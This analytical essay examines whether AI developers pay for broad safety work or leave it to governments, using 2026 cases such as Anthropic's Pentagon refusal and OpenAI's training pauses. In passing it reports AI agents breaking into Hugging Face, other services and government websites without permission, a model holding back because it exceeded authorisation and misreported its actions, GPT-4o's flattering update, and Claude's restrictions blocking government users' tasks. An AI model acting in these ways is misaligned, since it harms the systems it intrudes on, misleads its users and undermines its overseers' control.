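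Dario Amodei gives companies a larger role. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, he calls it "a no-brainer" for companies to act voluntarily and encourage others to follow. He is more cautious about governments, because their rules can destroy economic value and coerce people who doubt the risks and may turn out to be right. In early 2026 he therefore wanted limited rules while researchers looked for evidence that would justify stronger ones. On this view, the lack of a law is not a reason for developers to wait.

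### Who knows how a hospital works?

Hospitals usually know better than AI companies which of their computers keep patients alive. *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor for the Knight First Amendment Institute, gives an example of what developers can miss. Epic, which sells software to hospitals, built a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool seemed accurate in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in real hospitals. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which doctors do when they suspect sepsis.

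Wojciech Zaremba of the OpenAI Foundation applies similar reasoning to whole societies. OpenAI's early team believed that making AI benefit society depended mainly on solving alignment, but Zaremba now considers alignment only part of the task. He compares AI with electricity, which caused fires and electrocutions after Edison opened a power station in Manhattan in 1882. Insulated wires, circuit breakers, a national electrical code and independent testing by Underwriters Laboratories made it safer.

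This history supports a division of labour, but somebody still had to pay. Insurers helped fund Underwriters Laboratories because they paid for fire damage. No insurer has an equally strong reason to fund defences against AI if nobody can trace the harm or the losses would bankrupt everyone involved.

Developers also see what a new model can do before anyone outside the company does, so they can warn hospitals about attacks that will soon become easier. If hospitals know best how to protect themselves, that is a reason for developers to give them early warnings and money and let them decide how to use both. A company that believed this would offer hospitals more cash and fewer credits for its own models.

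### Is the danger small?

Some people at AI companies have sincerely doubted that there is much to protect against. While he was Meta's chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun publicly ridiculed the idea that AI threatened humanity. If he is right, spending heavily to prevent an AI catastrophe would be a waste.

Narayanan and Kapoor make a more detailed case for calm. They argue that AI will change society over decades, which gives institutions time to adjust. They expect slow change because inventing a method is much quicker than building a reliable product and persuading organisations to change how they work. Factories took nearly 40 years to gain much from electricity, since owners first had to redesign their buildings around it. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for at most 3.5% of working hours.

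Their argument works better for accidents than for attacks. A hospital may spend years approving a new tool and training its staff, while a criminal can start using it right away. They also expect the risks to come mainly from deploying AI rather than developing it, but the Hugging Face break-in happened during a test.

Narayanan and Kapoor may be right about the pace, but they still recommend resilience as the main approach to catastrophic risks. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, they warn that policymakers must invest heavily in resilience or risk having to adopt harsher and less effective measures. A developer that cites their forecast as a reason to do less is therefore ignoring their advice.

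OpenAI has long argued that society adapts to AI by using it, so releasing models gradually is safer than surprising everyone with a very powerful one. This is plausible for mistakes that users can see, such as false answers, but less reassuring for rare disasters, which give people little chance to learn by trial and error. Lehane also cites Greg Brockman's term for the time before attackers catch up, the "defenders window". If that time is running out, OpenAI has a reason to pay for repairs sooner.

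Another belief is that staying ahead is the best protection. In January 2026 Lehane published an agenda saying that the United States "must continue to outcompete China", according to Transformer's *The “guerilla warrior” who taught OpenAI to fight*. Anthropic also wants policy that will "keep America ahead in the AI race". A lead could help democratic countries set international rules and give their defenders better tools. But it does little to protect a hospital from a criminal using an open model that is a few months behind.

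The cost of helping the hospital would also hardly affect the race. A $100 million programme to repair free software would cost about 1.8% of what Anthropic spent on computing in the second quarter of 2026, or less than two days of that spending. A country whose leading developers are within a few months of one another wouldn't lose its lead because of that expense.

### Waiting for a government to step in

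David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal, thinks many company leaders want governments to act but have given up hope. In testimony to Canada's parliament, reproduced on openparliament.ca, he described chief executives as "a few years away from building something they are scared of". He said they want something to defuse the race but generally don't believe anything can. Krueger thinks they are wrong, because governments could restrict the supply of computer chips and the energy for data centres. He also said the desire to make "tons of money" was part of their motivation.

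This kind of despair can be self-fulfilling. If five chief executives each think regulation is impossible, none will try hard to get it, and politicians will hear little demand for it from the people who know the technology best.

Politicians have given developers some grounds for pessimism. When the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceXAI endorsed a slowdown in September 2026, The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown* quoted President Trump blaming "very negative forces" for exaggerated concerns. On 29 September, Trump signed a voluntary accord with Amodei, Brockman and the heads of Google, Meta and Nvidia, among others. The companies agreed to strengthen internal controls, hire independent auditors and set up board committees to read the auditors' reports. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026)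 quotes him as saying that the companies "understand that they have to self-police". Developers had asked the government to take responsibility, but the president left much of it with them, though the steps in the accord could later become law.

Developers have also helped to make governments more reluctant to act. *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety* (Kraus, 2025) describes how France proposed that the European Union's AI Act cover general-purpose models, then opposed binding rules for them 18 months later. In between, investors had put €105 million into the French developer Mistral. Mistral co-founder Cédric O, a former minister, warned that high compliance costs "could kill Mistral". Kraus mainly blames the Trump administration for the wider retreat, but judges that industry lobbying probably contributed. A company that lobbies against rules can't fairly cite their absence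 as proof that governments won't act.

### Which laws have developers supported?

OpenAI and Anthropic have both asked for regulation in general terms, but their positions on particular proposals have differed.

| Proposal | Main effect | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 1047 (2024, vetoed by the governor) | Safety plans for the largest models, with lawsuits by the state over catastrophic harm | Opposed it and preferred federal rules | Asked for changes, then said the benefits probably outweighed the costs |
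| Ten-year federal ban on most state AI laws (2025, dropped by the Senate) | No enforcement of state rules, and no federal rules to replace them | Had asked the White House for relief from state laws | Opposed it |
| California's SB 53 (2025, now law) | Published safety plans and reports of serious incidents | Asked for compliance with federal or European arrangements to count instead, but now lists it among laws it has supported | Endorsed it before the legislature passed it |
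| Companies' own federal proposals (2026) | National rules for the most capable models | Common tests and independent assessment, with federal rules overriding state ones | Mandatory testing, penalties and eventually a power to block dangerous models |

OpenAI's preference for federal law is reasonable in itself. Fifty different sets of rules would be expensive to follow, and a state regulator may lack the expertise or security clearance to test a dangerous model. But in 2024 and 2025 Congress wasn't close to passing a federal law, so in practice preferring one to a state bill meant having neither.

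The details of a federal proposal also show what its sponsor considers urgent. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), OpenAI's blueprint explains how federal law would override state law in far more detail than how to measure dangerous abilities or who would assess them. A government can cancel state rules in a day but needs years to build a competent testing body. Eight days later, Anthropic proposed a testing regime modelled on the one for aircraft. Anthropic (2026) wrote in July, when announcing a donation to an advocacy group, that transparency alone was no longer enough, a change from Amodei's call for limited rules six months earlier.

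OpenAI has since changed its position too. In September 2026, Lehane wrote that states should keep acting until Congress does, and endorsed four California bills. He acknowledged that OpenAI had previously declined to endorse some of them and attributed the change to a recent jump in AI's capabilities. The Hugging Face break-in two months earlier may also have contributed. All four bills had already passed the legislature, so OpenAI's support could still influence the governor but not the legislators' votes.

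One of the four, AB 1864, would make screening DNA orders compulsory. Supporting it counts as broad safety work, but the bill would place almost no burden on OpenAI, since the DNA companies would do the screening. OpenAI's support for another rule is better evidence of its sincerity. Lehane wants to require developers to notify any organisation whose systems their models break into during testing, a rule that would have applied to OpenAI itself in July.

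Public budgets get much less attention. Lehane's essay calls for "greater national preparedness", and Anthropic's July announcement says that governments need time to build capacity, but neither proposes a particular sum for hospitals, power grids or public health, or a levy on developers to pay for it. The claim that developers want the state to do the work is weakest here. Rules on AI companies can make new models safer, but hospitals would still need money for backups.

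### Where the political money went

Developers have long paid lobbyists. OpenAI's disclosed spending on federal lobbying rose from $260,000 in 2023 to $1.76 million in 2024. Much larger sums went into the 2026 elections, mostly through super PACs, political committees that can raise and spend unlimited amounts as long as they don't coordinate with candidates.

Of the two main networks, Leading the Future favours light regulation and a single national rulebook that overrides state laws. Public First wants stronger safeguards and, according to Axios' *Anthropic pours $20 million into AI policy fight* (2026), opposes overriding state laws unless a strong federal standard replaces them.

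| Donor | Recipient | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, investors in OpenAI | Leading the Future | $50 million |
| Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife Anna | Leading the Future | $25 million |
| Anthropic | Public First Action, the non-profit in the Public First network | $40 million, not for use in elections |
| Dario Amodei | Public First | $1 million |
| A group of OpenAI employees | Guardrails Alliance, a rival of Leading the Future | Over $200,000 pledged |

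Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, gives the figures for the investors, and Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, gives Amodei's. Developers, their leaders and their investors on both sides had together given more than $180 million by late September, according to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026). AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 races for Congress.

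The most expensive contest was a Democratic primary in New York. Alex Bores, one of the candidates, had co-written the state's RAISE Act, which makes large developers publish safety plans and report serious incidents. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million opposing him, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. He lost to Micah Lasher, who also campaigned on AI safety.

Lehane lists the RAISE Act among the laws that OpenAI has supported, but OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, gave $25 million to a group that tried to end the political career of a man who co-wrote it. OpenAI says no outside political group represents its views. Brockman said he had donated personally and disagreed with some of the group's spending, according to Stan (2026), in *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation*. He told staff in June that he had no plans to give the second $25 million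 that the group expected. OpenAI employees had criticised the donation as an attempt by the company's leaders to block regulation. The episode is good evidence that OpenAI's leaders didn't all want what the company said it wanted, but weaker evidence that the company was insincere.

Anthropic's $40 million is ten times what Glasswing donated in cash to open-source security. This is roughly what one would expect if the company thinks government action matters more than anything it could fund itself. The spending could also be good business. Anthropic markets itself as the careful developer, so strict rules would burden it less than a careless rival, and it supports export controls that would hold back Chinese competitors. When David Sacks was the White House's AI adviser, he accused Anthropic of frightening people to shape regulation in its favour. Anthropic's restriction on the money also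 matters less than it seems, because a group that receives $40 million for public education can spend more of its other donors' money on elections.

Political spending is also in tension with the argument from authority. If an unelected company shouldn't decide how society protects itself, it should hesitate before spending millions to influence the people who do decide. Campaign Legal Center makes this complaint about both sides, arguing that a small group of donors drowns out everyone else. Anthropic could reply, with the same reasoning developers use to justify racing, that staying out would have left Leading the Future to compete alone for votes in Congress. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026) reports that Leading the Future planned to spend $125 million.

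### Believing what pays

People often sincerely come to believe what suits their interests, which psychologists call motivated reasoning. They usually do this by looking harder for flaws in unwelcome arguments than in welcome ones.

Linda Babcock and colleagues (1995) measured the effect in *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining*. They gave pairs of students the file of a real lawsuit over a motorcycle accident. One student played the injured rider and the other played the driver, and they tried to agree on a payment. The students also guessed what a judge had awarded, with a bonus for accuracy. Among pairs who learned their roles before reading the file, 28% failed to settle, compared with 6% of pairs who learned them afterwards. Knowing their roles had affected how the students read the evidence, despite the bonus for accurate guesses.

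Most AI executives already owned shares when evidence about the dangers of the newest models arrived, so they read it the way the students who knew their side read the file. An executive with shares worth $100 million may honestly find the case for leaving hospitals to the government more convincing than an equally intelligent person without them would. An outsider can't tell this honest belief from a calculation of profit, because both lead to the same decision. Asking the executive doesn't help, since the answer would be sincere.

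Hiring can also leave a company with mostly convenient beliefs, even if no one changes their mind. Suppose half of 1,000 researchers think the danger is small and half think it is large. If 40% of the first group and 10% of the second join a developer, it hires 200 people who think the danger is small and 50 who think it is large, so 80% of its researchers think the danger is small. Anthropic may have the opposite imbalance, because it attracts people who worry about AI and believe that a careful company should build it.

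Motivated reasoning is therefore an explanation to use carefully. It could explain Anthropic's belief that the danger is serious, which helps to sell Claude, as easily as the view that the danger is small. Campaigners whose careers depend on public alarm have interests too. Having a motive for a belief also doesn't determine whether the belief is true, since an umbrella seller who forecasts rain may be biased but right.

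### People with nothing to gain

The best defence of the developers is that many outsiders hold the same views. Narayanan and Kapoor don't need AI companies to prosper, but they still expect society to have time to adapt. Leahy wants governments to restrain the industry, yet he still thinks protecting society is governments' job. If people with such different interests find these arguments convincing, the arguments probably have some merit, and developers may have accepted them for the same reasons.

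But the outsiders draw different conclusions about money. Leahy would make polluters pay, Narayanan and Kapoor want heavy investment in resilience, and Krueger would restrict developers' chips. None of them argues that a rich developer should withhold money from hospitals that need help.

Self-interest is most likely to be influencing developers when they share the outsiders' premises but leave out the conclusion that would cost them money. A developer can consistently believe that the state should decide how to protect hospitals and also ask to be taxed to pay for that protection. OpenAI and Anthropic have asked for tests, audits and penalties, some of which would cost them a good deal. If they also asked for the tax, it would be much easier to believe that they are waiting for the government rather than saving money.

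## When have developers given up revenue for safety?

In 2026, two AI developers seem to have knowingly taken losses to protect others, which would suggest that they don't care only about money. Anthropic lost its work for the American military because it kept two limits on how the military could use Claude, and OpenAI halted training and held back a new model.

A sacrifice like these is good evidence against the profit explanation only if it passes three tests:

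- The cost was real, and the company could see it coming.
- Higher sales or a better reputation didn't soon repay it.
- The company could have done otherwise.

An earlier decision by Anthropic is weak evidence of what it would knowingly give up for safety. Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 and, by its own account in *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023), used it for safety research instead of releasing it. OpenAI launched ChatGPT that November and had about 100 million users within two months. Anthropic may have given up billions of dollars, but hardly anyone knew in spring 2022 how popular chatbots would be.

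A company that gives up revenue for safety may also recover it by luck. Suppose a company that refuses a contract expects a 60% chance of losing $3 billion and a 40% chance of gaining $1 billion from the publicity. Its expected loss is $1.4 billion. Even if the publicity makes the company richer, it took a bet that a profit-seeking company would have turned down.

### Anthropic's refusal

Until shortly before Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, Claude was the only AI system that could run in the department's classified cloud, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Notifies Lawmakers Anthropic Is a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026). Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security work, but its contracts still ruled out lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. On 24 February 2026, Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, met Dario Amodei and gave Anthropic three days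 to accept "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic refused on 26 February (dates from Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label*, 2026).

When Amodei announced the refusal, he wrote that today's AI was not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons. He also acknowledged that the Pentagon had threatened to call Anthropic a "supply chain risk" if it kept refusing, so the company knew roughly what it was risking.

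The government carried out the threat. President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and within hours OpenAI had its own deal with the Pentagon. Anthropic responded that "no amount of intimidation or punishment" would change its position. On 3 March Hegseth formally designated the company a risk under a 2018 law, which lets agencies exclude technology that someone might sabotage or manipulate against the government. Three days later the Pentagon ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

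### What the refusal cost

The most certain loss was a $200 million Anthropic contract that the Pentagon terminated, according to Fortune's *Can Anthropic's CFO sell Wall Street on an AI firm*. Anthropic's revenue was then running at about $14 billion a year, so the contract was worth about five days' sales.

Anthropic's finance chief, Krishna Rao, gave much higher estimates when the company sued in March. In court filings quoted in The Standard's *Anthropic executives say Pentagon blacklisting could hit billions in sales harm reputation*, he estimated that hundreds of millions of dollars of 2026 revenue were at risk in defence work alone, and "multiple billions" across the whole business. A loss of $3 billion would have been about a fifth of a year's revenue at February's rate.

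Rao had a reason to make the harm sound severe, since he was asking a court to stop it. A few days earlier, Amodei (2026) had reassured customers in *Where things stand with the Department of War* that the designation left the "vast majority" of them unaffected. Both men could have been right, since the designation covered only Claude's use as a direct part of Pentagon contracts, but nervous customers might have avoided Claude even for uses the law allowed.

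It is less clear whether Anthropic soon made up the lost revenue. On 28 February Claude passed ChatGPT to become the most popular free app on Apple's American store, according to Lightsource. Replacing the $200 million contract would take about 830,000 new subscribers paying $20 a month for a year. Replacing $3 billion would take 12.5 million, which is a lot to expect from one burst of publicity.

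Anthropic's total revenue did grow by far more than $3 billion. Particle News reports that its annualized revenue reached $47 billion within months, and that a new funding round valued the company at about $965 billion, up from $380 billion at the time of the dispute. But much of the company's growth came from Claude Code, its tool for programmers, and few programmers are likely to choose a coding tool because of its maker's views on drones, so Anthropic might have grown just as fast if it had signed.

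The refusal may also have helped Anthropic recruit. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a court brief supporting the company, which suggests that it gained respect among the researchers it competes to hire.

Anthropic did not regain its military business, however. In June the Pentagon said it had moved at least two thirds of its AI work off Claude, and Hegseth wrote that the department had expelled Anthropic "forever", according to Fortune (2026). Anthropic's October prospectus still warned that the dispute could lead customers to delay purchases or demand extra protection in their contracts, according to Nolan.

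Anthropic clearly could have kept the work, because the Pentagon had offered it a way to do so. Its refusal therefore easily passes two of the tests. The evidence is mixed on whether Anthropic gained enough in return to make up for the lost work, but Amodei could hardly have counted on a high app ranking when he turned Hegseth down.

### Two courts, two explanations

Judges disagree about what the government was punishing Anthropic for. On 27 August Rita Lin, a federal district judge, ruled that the government had acted illegally. She wrote that officials wanted to make an example of Anthropic for its "arrogance" in criticising them (Fortune's *Judge* (2026)). She barred the government from enforcing a set of measures against the company, according to CBS News' *Judge rules Trump administration illegally punished AI firm Anthropic*.

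A month later, in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the exclusion under the 2018 law by two votes to one. The majority held that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for its opinions about AI regulation. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the court probably will.

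Anthropic's limits on Claude were enough to lose it the work, if the appeals court is right. But if Lin is right, part of the loss came from Anthropic's criticism of the government, and a company that kept the same limits but criticised the government less might have lost less.

The appeals court also noted that Claude's built-in restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing tasks government users requested. The majority treated this as a reason to distrust the product. It is also evidence that Anthropic's restrictions affected real work, although those incidents may not have involved weapons or surveillance.

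### Who gained from Anthropic's limits?

Anthropic meant its refusal to protect Americans the military might watch and anyone an unreliable weapon might kill. Very few of them would have known about this protection or paid for it, so the refusal did protect outsiders. It also spared Anthropic the risk of a scandal if a Claude-guided weapon hit the wrong target, but the company could have left that risk to the Pentagon, as most arms suppliers do.

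Anthropic's refusal protected the public only from uses of Claude, though, and the Pentagon turned to other developers. Altman said that OpenAI's agreement also respected a ban on domestic mass surveillance and kept humans responsible for the use of force. If that holds in practice, the public gets similar protection from OpenAI at much less cost to the developer. Otherwise, Anthropic's refusal mostly protected the public for the months that the Pentagon needed to switch.

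Anthropic may also have wanted to stay in control of its own product. A company that gives in to a government once will find it harder to refuse the next demand. That motive is self-interested, but it is different from simply pursuing revenue.

The refusal doesn't show that Anthropic generally puts safety first. On the day Hegseth met Amodei, a new scaling policy took effect in which Anthropic, because of its competitors, dropped its promise to pause unilaterally. The refusal came within three days of that change and kept a different limit, which a competitor was willing to do without.

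### OpenAI stops and restarts

OpenAI's restraint came in several parts, most of them short.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| After the Hugging Face break-in in July | Paused some training of its latest models for two weeks |
| 7 August | Slowed work on its next model, Astra |
| 18 August | Disclosed that its largest planned training run was on hold |
| 28 August | Restarted that run |
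| Early September | Released GPT-6 Astra |
| Week of 21 September | Paused training of its most advanced models again |
| 28 September | Announced that it was holding back GPT-6.1 Astra |
| 23 October | Published its new security measures for training |

The pauses concerned reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for good results. According to Fortune (2026), the agents that broke into Hugging Face had also hacked four other services, which OpenAI hasn't named. OpenAI wrote in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that tighter security had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research".

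OpenAI didn't say how much the delays cost. The clearest figure it gave is for monitoring. It now uses automated systems to monitor what its most capable models do with tools during training and tests, which adds roughly 20% to the computing needed to run those models. Unlike the cost of a two-week pause, this cost is ongoing. If OpenAI spent $1 billion a year running the monitored models, monitoring would cost another $200 million a year.

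A pause in training may cost less than it seems, because a company can use some of the idle chips to serve customers. Siddiqui's *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (2026) points out that OpenAI was short of computing power when Altman began discussing a joint slowdown in September. Demand for Astra was so high that the company had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200-a-month plan. This shortage can't explain the August pause, since OpenAI restarted the large run before it released Astra, but it could have made the second pause, in late September, less costly.

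### Did OpenAI have a choice in August?

OpenAI slowed Astra because it could not rule out that the model had "critical" hacking abilities. Its own Preparedness Framework required it to slow down until it had the right safeguards, as Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported. But OpenAI wrote that framework and could have rewritten it. California's SB 53 allows penalties of up to $1 million per violation when a large developer breaks its own published framework, though that amount is trivial for a company of OpenAI's size.

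The break-in left the company with less choice. State attorneys general were demanding explanations, and another attack by the same kind of agent would have been very expensive. Suppose the delays cost $500 million and a second break-in would have cost $10 billion in settlements and lost customers. The pause would then pay for itself if it cut the chance of another break-in by more than five percentage points. These sums are invented, but the real ones would plausibly also favour a pause.

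The August pause is weak evidence against the profit explanation. It protected outsiders, because the next victim might have been another non-customer like Hugging Face. But it also reduced OpenAI's exposure to lawsuits, so a company that cared only about its owners would have had good reason to do the same.

By 1 September, when it published *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI had concluded that Astra did have critical hacking abilities and that its safeguards were now good enough for release. OpenAI limited the most advanced abilities to a small group of testers at first. Overall, the restraint delayed Astra by weeks.

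### The model that failed its tests

GPT-6.1 Astra is a better example. OpenAI had planned to release it in October in ChatGPT and its coding product, Codex, but held it back. *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that the model did worse than its predecessor on tests of whether it stayed within what it was authorised to do and how it reported its own actions. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar". NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026) attributes the decision to concerns OpenAI's researchers had raised, and calls it a delay where Kanchwala calls it a cancellation.

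OpenAI had more choice here than in August. It could have called a small decline acceptable or released the model with a warning. The timing was also awkward because the company announced the decision the day before its annual conference for software developers.

The White House was to host AI executives on the same day as the conference, and OpenAI had just disclosed that its agents had entered government websites without permission. Holding back a model therefore also made the company look responsible at a useful time.

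The direct cost was probably small, because customers could keep paying for the existing Astra. If an upgrade raises sales by 2%, a month's delay costs 2% of one month's revenue, or less than 0.2% of a year's. The cost would be higher if customers left for a rival's newer model and stayed there. But releasing the upgrade could also have lost customers, because businesses don't want an agent that exceeds its instructions and misreports what it did.

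Outsiders benefited because the agent might have broken into their systems. As with Anthropic's limits, they gained no protection against anyone else's model.

### A release the testers doubted

In April 2025 OpenAI faced a similar but smaller choice and made the opposite decision. It had prepared an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. Some of its expert testers thought the update's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but automated tests looked good and the users who tried it seemed to like it. OpenAI released the update on 25 April.

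The new version flattered people excessively, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days after launch. On 2 May, the company wrote in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that it had chosen to launch because of positive signals from users, and that "this was the wrong call". It didn't name who made the decision. It promised to block future launches over testers' doubts even when the metrics looked good.

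OpenAI would have lost little by waiting, since the old version still worked, but the update was likely to increase use of the product. That November, The New York Times reported that people who received the new version in trials were more likely to return to ChatGPT each day.

This fits the profit explanation, but OpenAI may simply have trusted what it could measure. The testers had no score to support their impression, and the company's launch process didn't include a test for flattery. The researchers who objected to GPT-6.1 Astra 17 months later had two test results. OpenAI may have become more careful by then, or it may still have been more willing to act on test results than on testers' doubts.

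The people at risk in 2025 were mainly ChatGPT users. The case shows that OpenAI didn't always put caution first even for its customers, but it is weak evidence of how the company treats people who don't use its products.

### Rare, cheap or good publicity

Sceptics argue that developers give up revenue for safety only rarely, or when doing so is cheap or good publicity. Much of this is fair. OpenAI's pauses lasted weeks, its held-back model was an upgrade to one it was already selling, and both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public, so a reputation for caution could help them. A developer that often made large sacrifices might also fall behind, so the companies still in the lead may be those that rarely make them.

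It is hard for outsiders to judge how rarely developers give up revenue for safety. A company may never mention that it abandoned a dangerous project early, or that it overruled its safety staff. Both kinds of decision could be much more common than they appear from the news.

Anthropic's refusal is the hardest case for the sceptics. They can reply that the publicity was worth more than the contract, and they may be right. But if Anthropic had signed, they would have said that it wanted the Pentagon's money. A theory that explains both decisions equally well couldn't have predicted which one Anthropic would make, so neither is evidence for it. Admirers of the company can make the same mistake by calling refusal principled and signing a responsible way to keep its influence.

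Sceptics can avoid the problem by making a prediction that could fail. Anyone who predicted in February that Anthropic would give way once the punishment became serious was still wrong in late November, when the company was fighting the designation in court. A narrower prediction has done better, that developers will sometimes give up money to restrain their own models but won't give up comparable sums to protect people from anyone else's. Neither Anthropic's refusal nor OpenAI's pauses contradict it.

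## What evidence would separate the explanations?

Most of what AI developers have done so far fits more than one explanation. Anthropic's preference for giving credits rather than cash, for example, fits both the profit and the internal roles explanations, so more examples like it won't separate the two. Useful evidence comes from events after which the explanations predict different behavior.

Each row of the table covers a single change and gives the effect on broad safety work that each explanation would predict if it were the only true one. The last row gives predictions about the developer's political position instead. Predictions that differ from others in the same row are in bold.

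| What changes | Profit | Competition | Internal roles | Purpose | Someone else's job |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Courts make developers pay for more of the harm their models do to strangers | **Small rise** | No change | No change | No change | No change |
| The closest rival falls a year behind | No change | **Rise** | No change | No change | No change |
| A safety team gains (or loses) authority and budget | No lasting change | No lasting change | **Rise (or fall)** | No lasting change | No lasting change |
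| Investors who want higher returns take control, with the same stated purpose | **Fall** | No change | No change | No change | No change |
| The same owners add protecting outsiders to the stated purpose | No change | No change | No change | **Rise** | No change |
| A government takes over hospital backups and taxes all developers to pay for them | **Opposes the tax** | **Accepts it, since rivals pay too** | No clear prediction | No clear prediction | **Supports the tax** |

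In the first row, profit predicts only a small rise because most lawsuits concern a developer's own models. Product safety should rise much more.

Under most of the explanations, a developer would stop paying for backups once the state did, so the last row is about a tax instead. A government's refusal to act is also a good test, because a developer that was sincerely waiting for the state should then do the work itself or campaign harder. President Trump's remark in September 2026 that companies have to "self-police" was close to such a refusal.

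The American government may soon take over at least one task, setting up ways to report AI incidents. Hashim and Irwin (2026), in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*, report that its Super Intelligence Force held its first meeting in October and gave this job to Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official. Developers that want the state to handle such tasks ought to report their own incidents quickly, including the embarrassing ones.

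Real changes seldom come one at a time, so researchers need comparisons that hold as much as possible constant.

### Before and after a share listing

Anthropic's listing in November 2026 should eventually provide a test of the profit explanation. Researchers would need the share of its money, computing and staff time that went to broad safety work in each quarter, from about two years before the listing to two years after. They could use the same figures for an unlisted developer to estimate what would have happened without the listing.

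Comparing a developer that has listed its shares with one that hasn't can help show whether shareholder pressure affects safety practices. Z.ai, the Chinese developer of the GLM models, listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. Its grade in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which covers the safety practices of nine developers, fell from D to D- between the winter 2025 and summer 2026 editions. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer that hadn't listed, fell further, from D to F, so Z.ai's fall alone is weak evidence of pressure from new shareholders. Part of both falls may also come from a change in the measure, because the institute had added one reviewer and two indicators, on safety incidents and military use.

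The main flaw of this comparison is that companies prepare for a listing long before it happens. A developer may cut unprofitable work a year beforehand to improve its accounts, or add safety projects to look responsible, so the "before" figures already include part of the listing's effect.

A change of legal form under the same owner would test the purpose explanation. xAI gave up its status as a benefit corporation in May 2024, while Elon Musk remained in control. In February 2026 SpaceX, another of Musk's companies, bought xAI. By July xAI had dropped from fourth to seventh in the Index and had failed to answer the institute's survey for the first time since the first edition. The drop is weak evidence about the change of legal form, because the first edition came out in December 2024 and so there is no earlier score to compare. It is also weak evidence about the purchase, since Musk ran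 both companies.

### The OpenAI Foundation beside OpenAI

OpenAI and its foundation share a mission and many directors, but the foundation has no model to sell or launch. If the foundation funds work that the company turned down, the mission can't explain the company's refusal. To check this, researchers would need a list of the proposals each organisation received, with its decisions and reasons.

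The main flaw in comparing OpenAI with its foundation is that the two can divide the work. When the Future of Life Institute asked developers whether they had a plan to keep very capable AI controllable, safe and beneficial, OpenAI's answer included the foundation's $25 billion commitment. The company may do less because the foundation exists, so a low figure for the company wouldn't show that it would neglect the work without the foundation.

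Wojciech Zaremba's move from the company to the foundation, to lead its resilience programme, is a smaller but cleaner comparison. His budget and employer changed, while his beliefs probably stayed much the same. If he now funds projects that he proposed without success inside the company, something other than his beliefs was the obstacle.

### Counting papers after a reorganisation

OpenAI closed two safety teams in 2024, Superalignment in May and AGI Readiness in October. If internal roles matter, its safety work should have fallen relative to that of developers that kept their teams. The Future of Life Institute has published a count of technical safety papers relevant to extreme risks, which is a rough measure of this work. The count builds on a list that the researcher Zach Stein-Perlman kept until July 2025.

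| Developer | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | January to May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 7 | 11 | 20 | 8 |
| Google DeepMind | 13 | 11 | 9 | 7 |
| OpenAI | 2 | 12 | 9 | 5 |

The estimated effect of the closures on OpenAI's paper count depends almost entirely on which developer is used to represent what would have happened without them. From 2024 to 2025, OpenAI's count fell by three, while Google DeepMind's fell by two and Anthropic's rose by nine. The closures therefore reduced OpenAI's count by one paper if Google DeepMind is the comparison, or by 12 if Anthropic is.

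Anthropic is a poor comparison for OpenAI because some of OpenAI's safety researchers went to work there. Each paper they wrote at Anthropic instead of OpenAI widens the gap between the two companies' paper counts by two, although the total number of papers stays the same. Google DeepMind is also an imperfect comparison, since Google moved its responsible AI teams in the same spring.

OpenAI published five papers in the first five months of 2026, a rate of 12 a year, which matches 2024 and gives no sign of a collapse. But papers can appear many months after the research, and some of those from 2024 may be the closed team's last work. The count also leaves out policy research, which was AGI Readiness's main job. Monthly figures for the staff and computing assigned to each safety task would be far better data. Even those would share this comparison's main flaw, because companies don't reorganise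 at random and managers may close the teams whose work they already valued least.

### When the government holds a rival back

In June 2026, days after Anthropic released its public model Fable 5, the US Commerce Department ordered the company to suspend it, citing national security. For Anthropic's rivals this was close to an experiment, because the order eased the competition they faced for reasons unrelated to their own safety spending. If competition limits their safety work, they should have done more of it during the suspension. Weekly records of how OpenAI and Google assigned staff and computing power would show whether they did.

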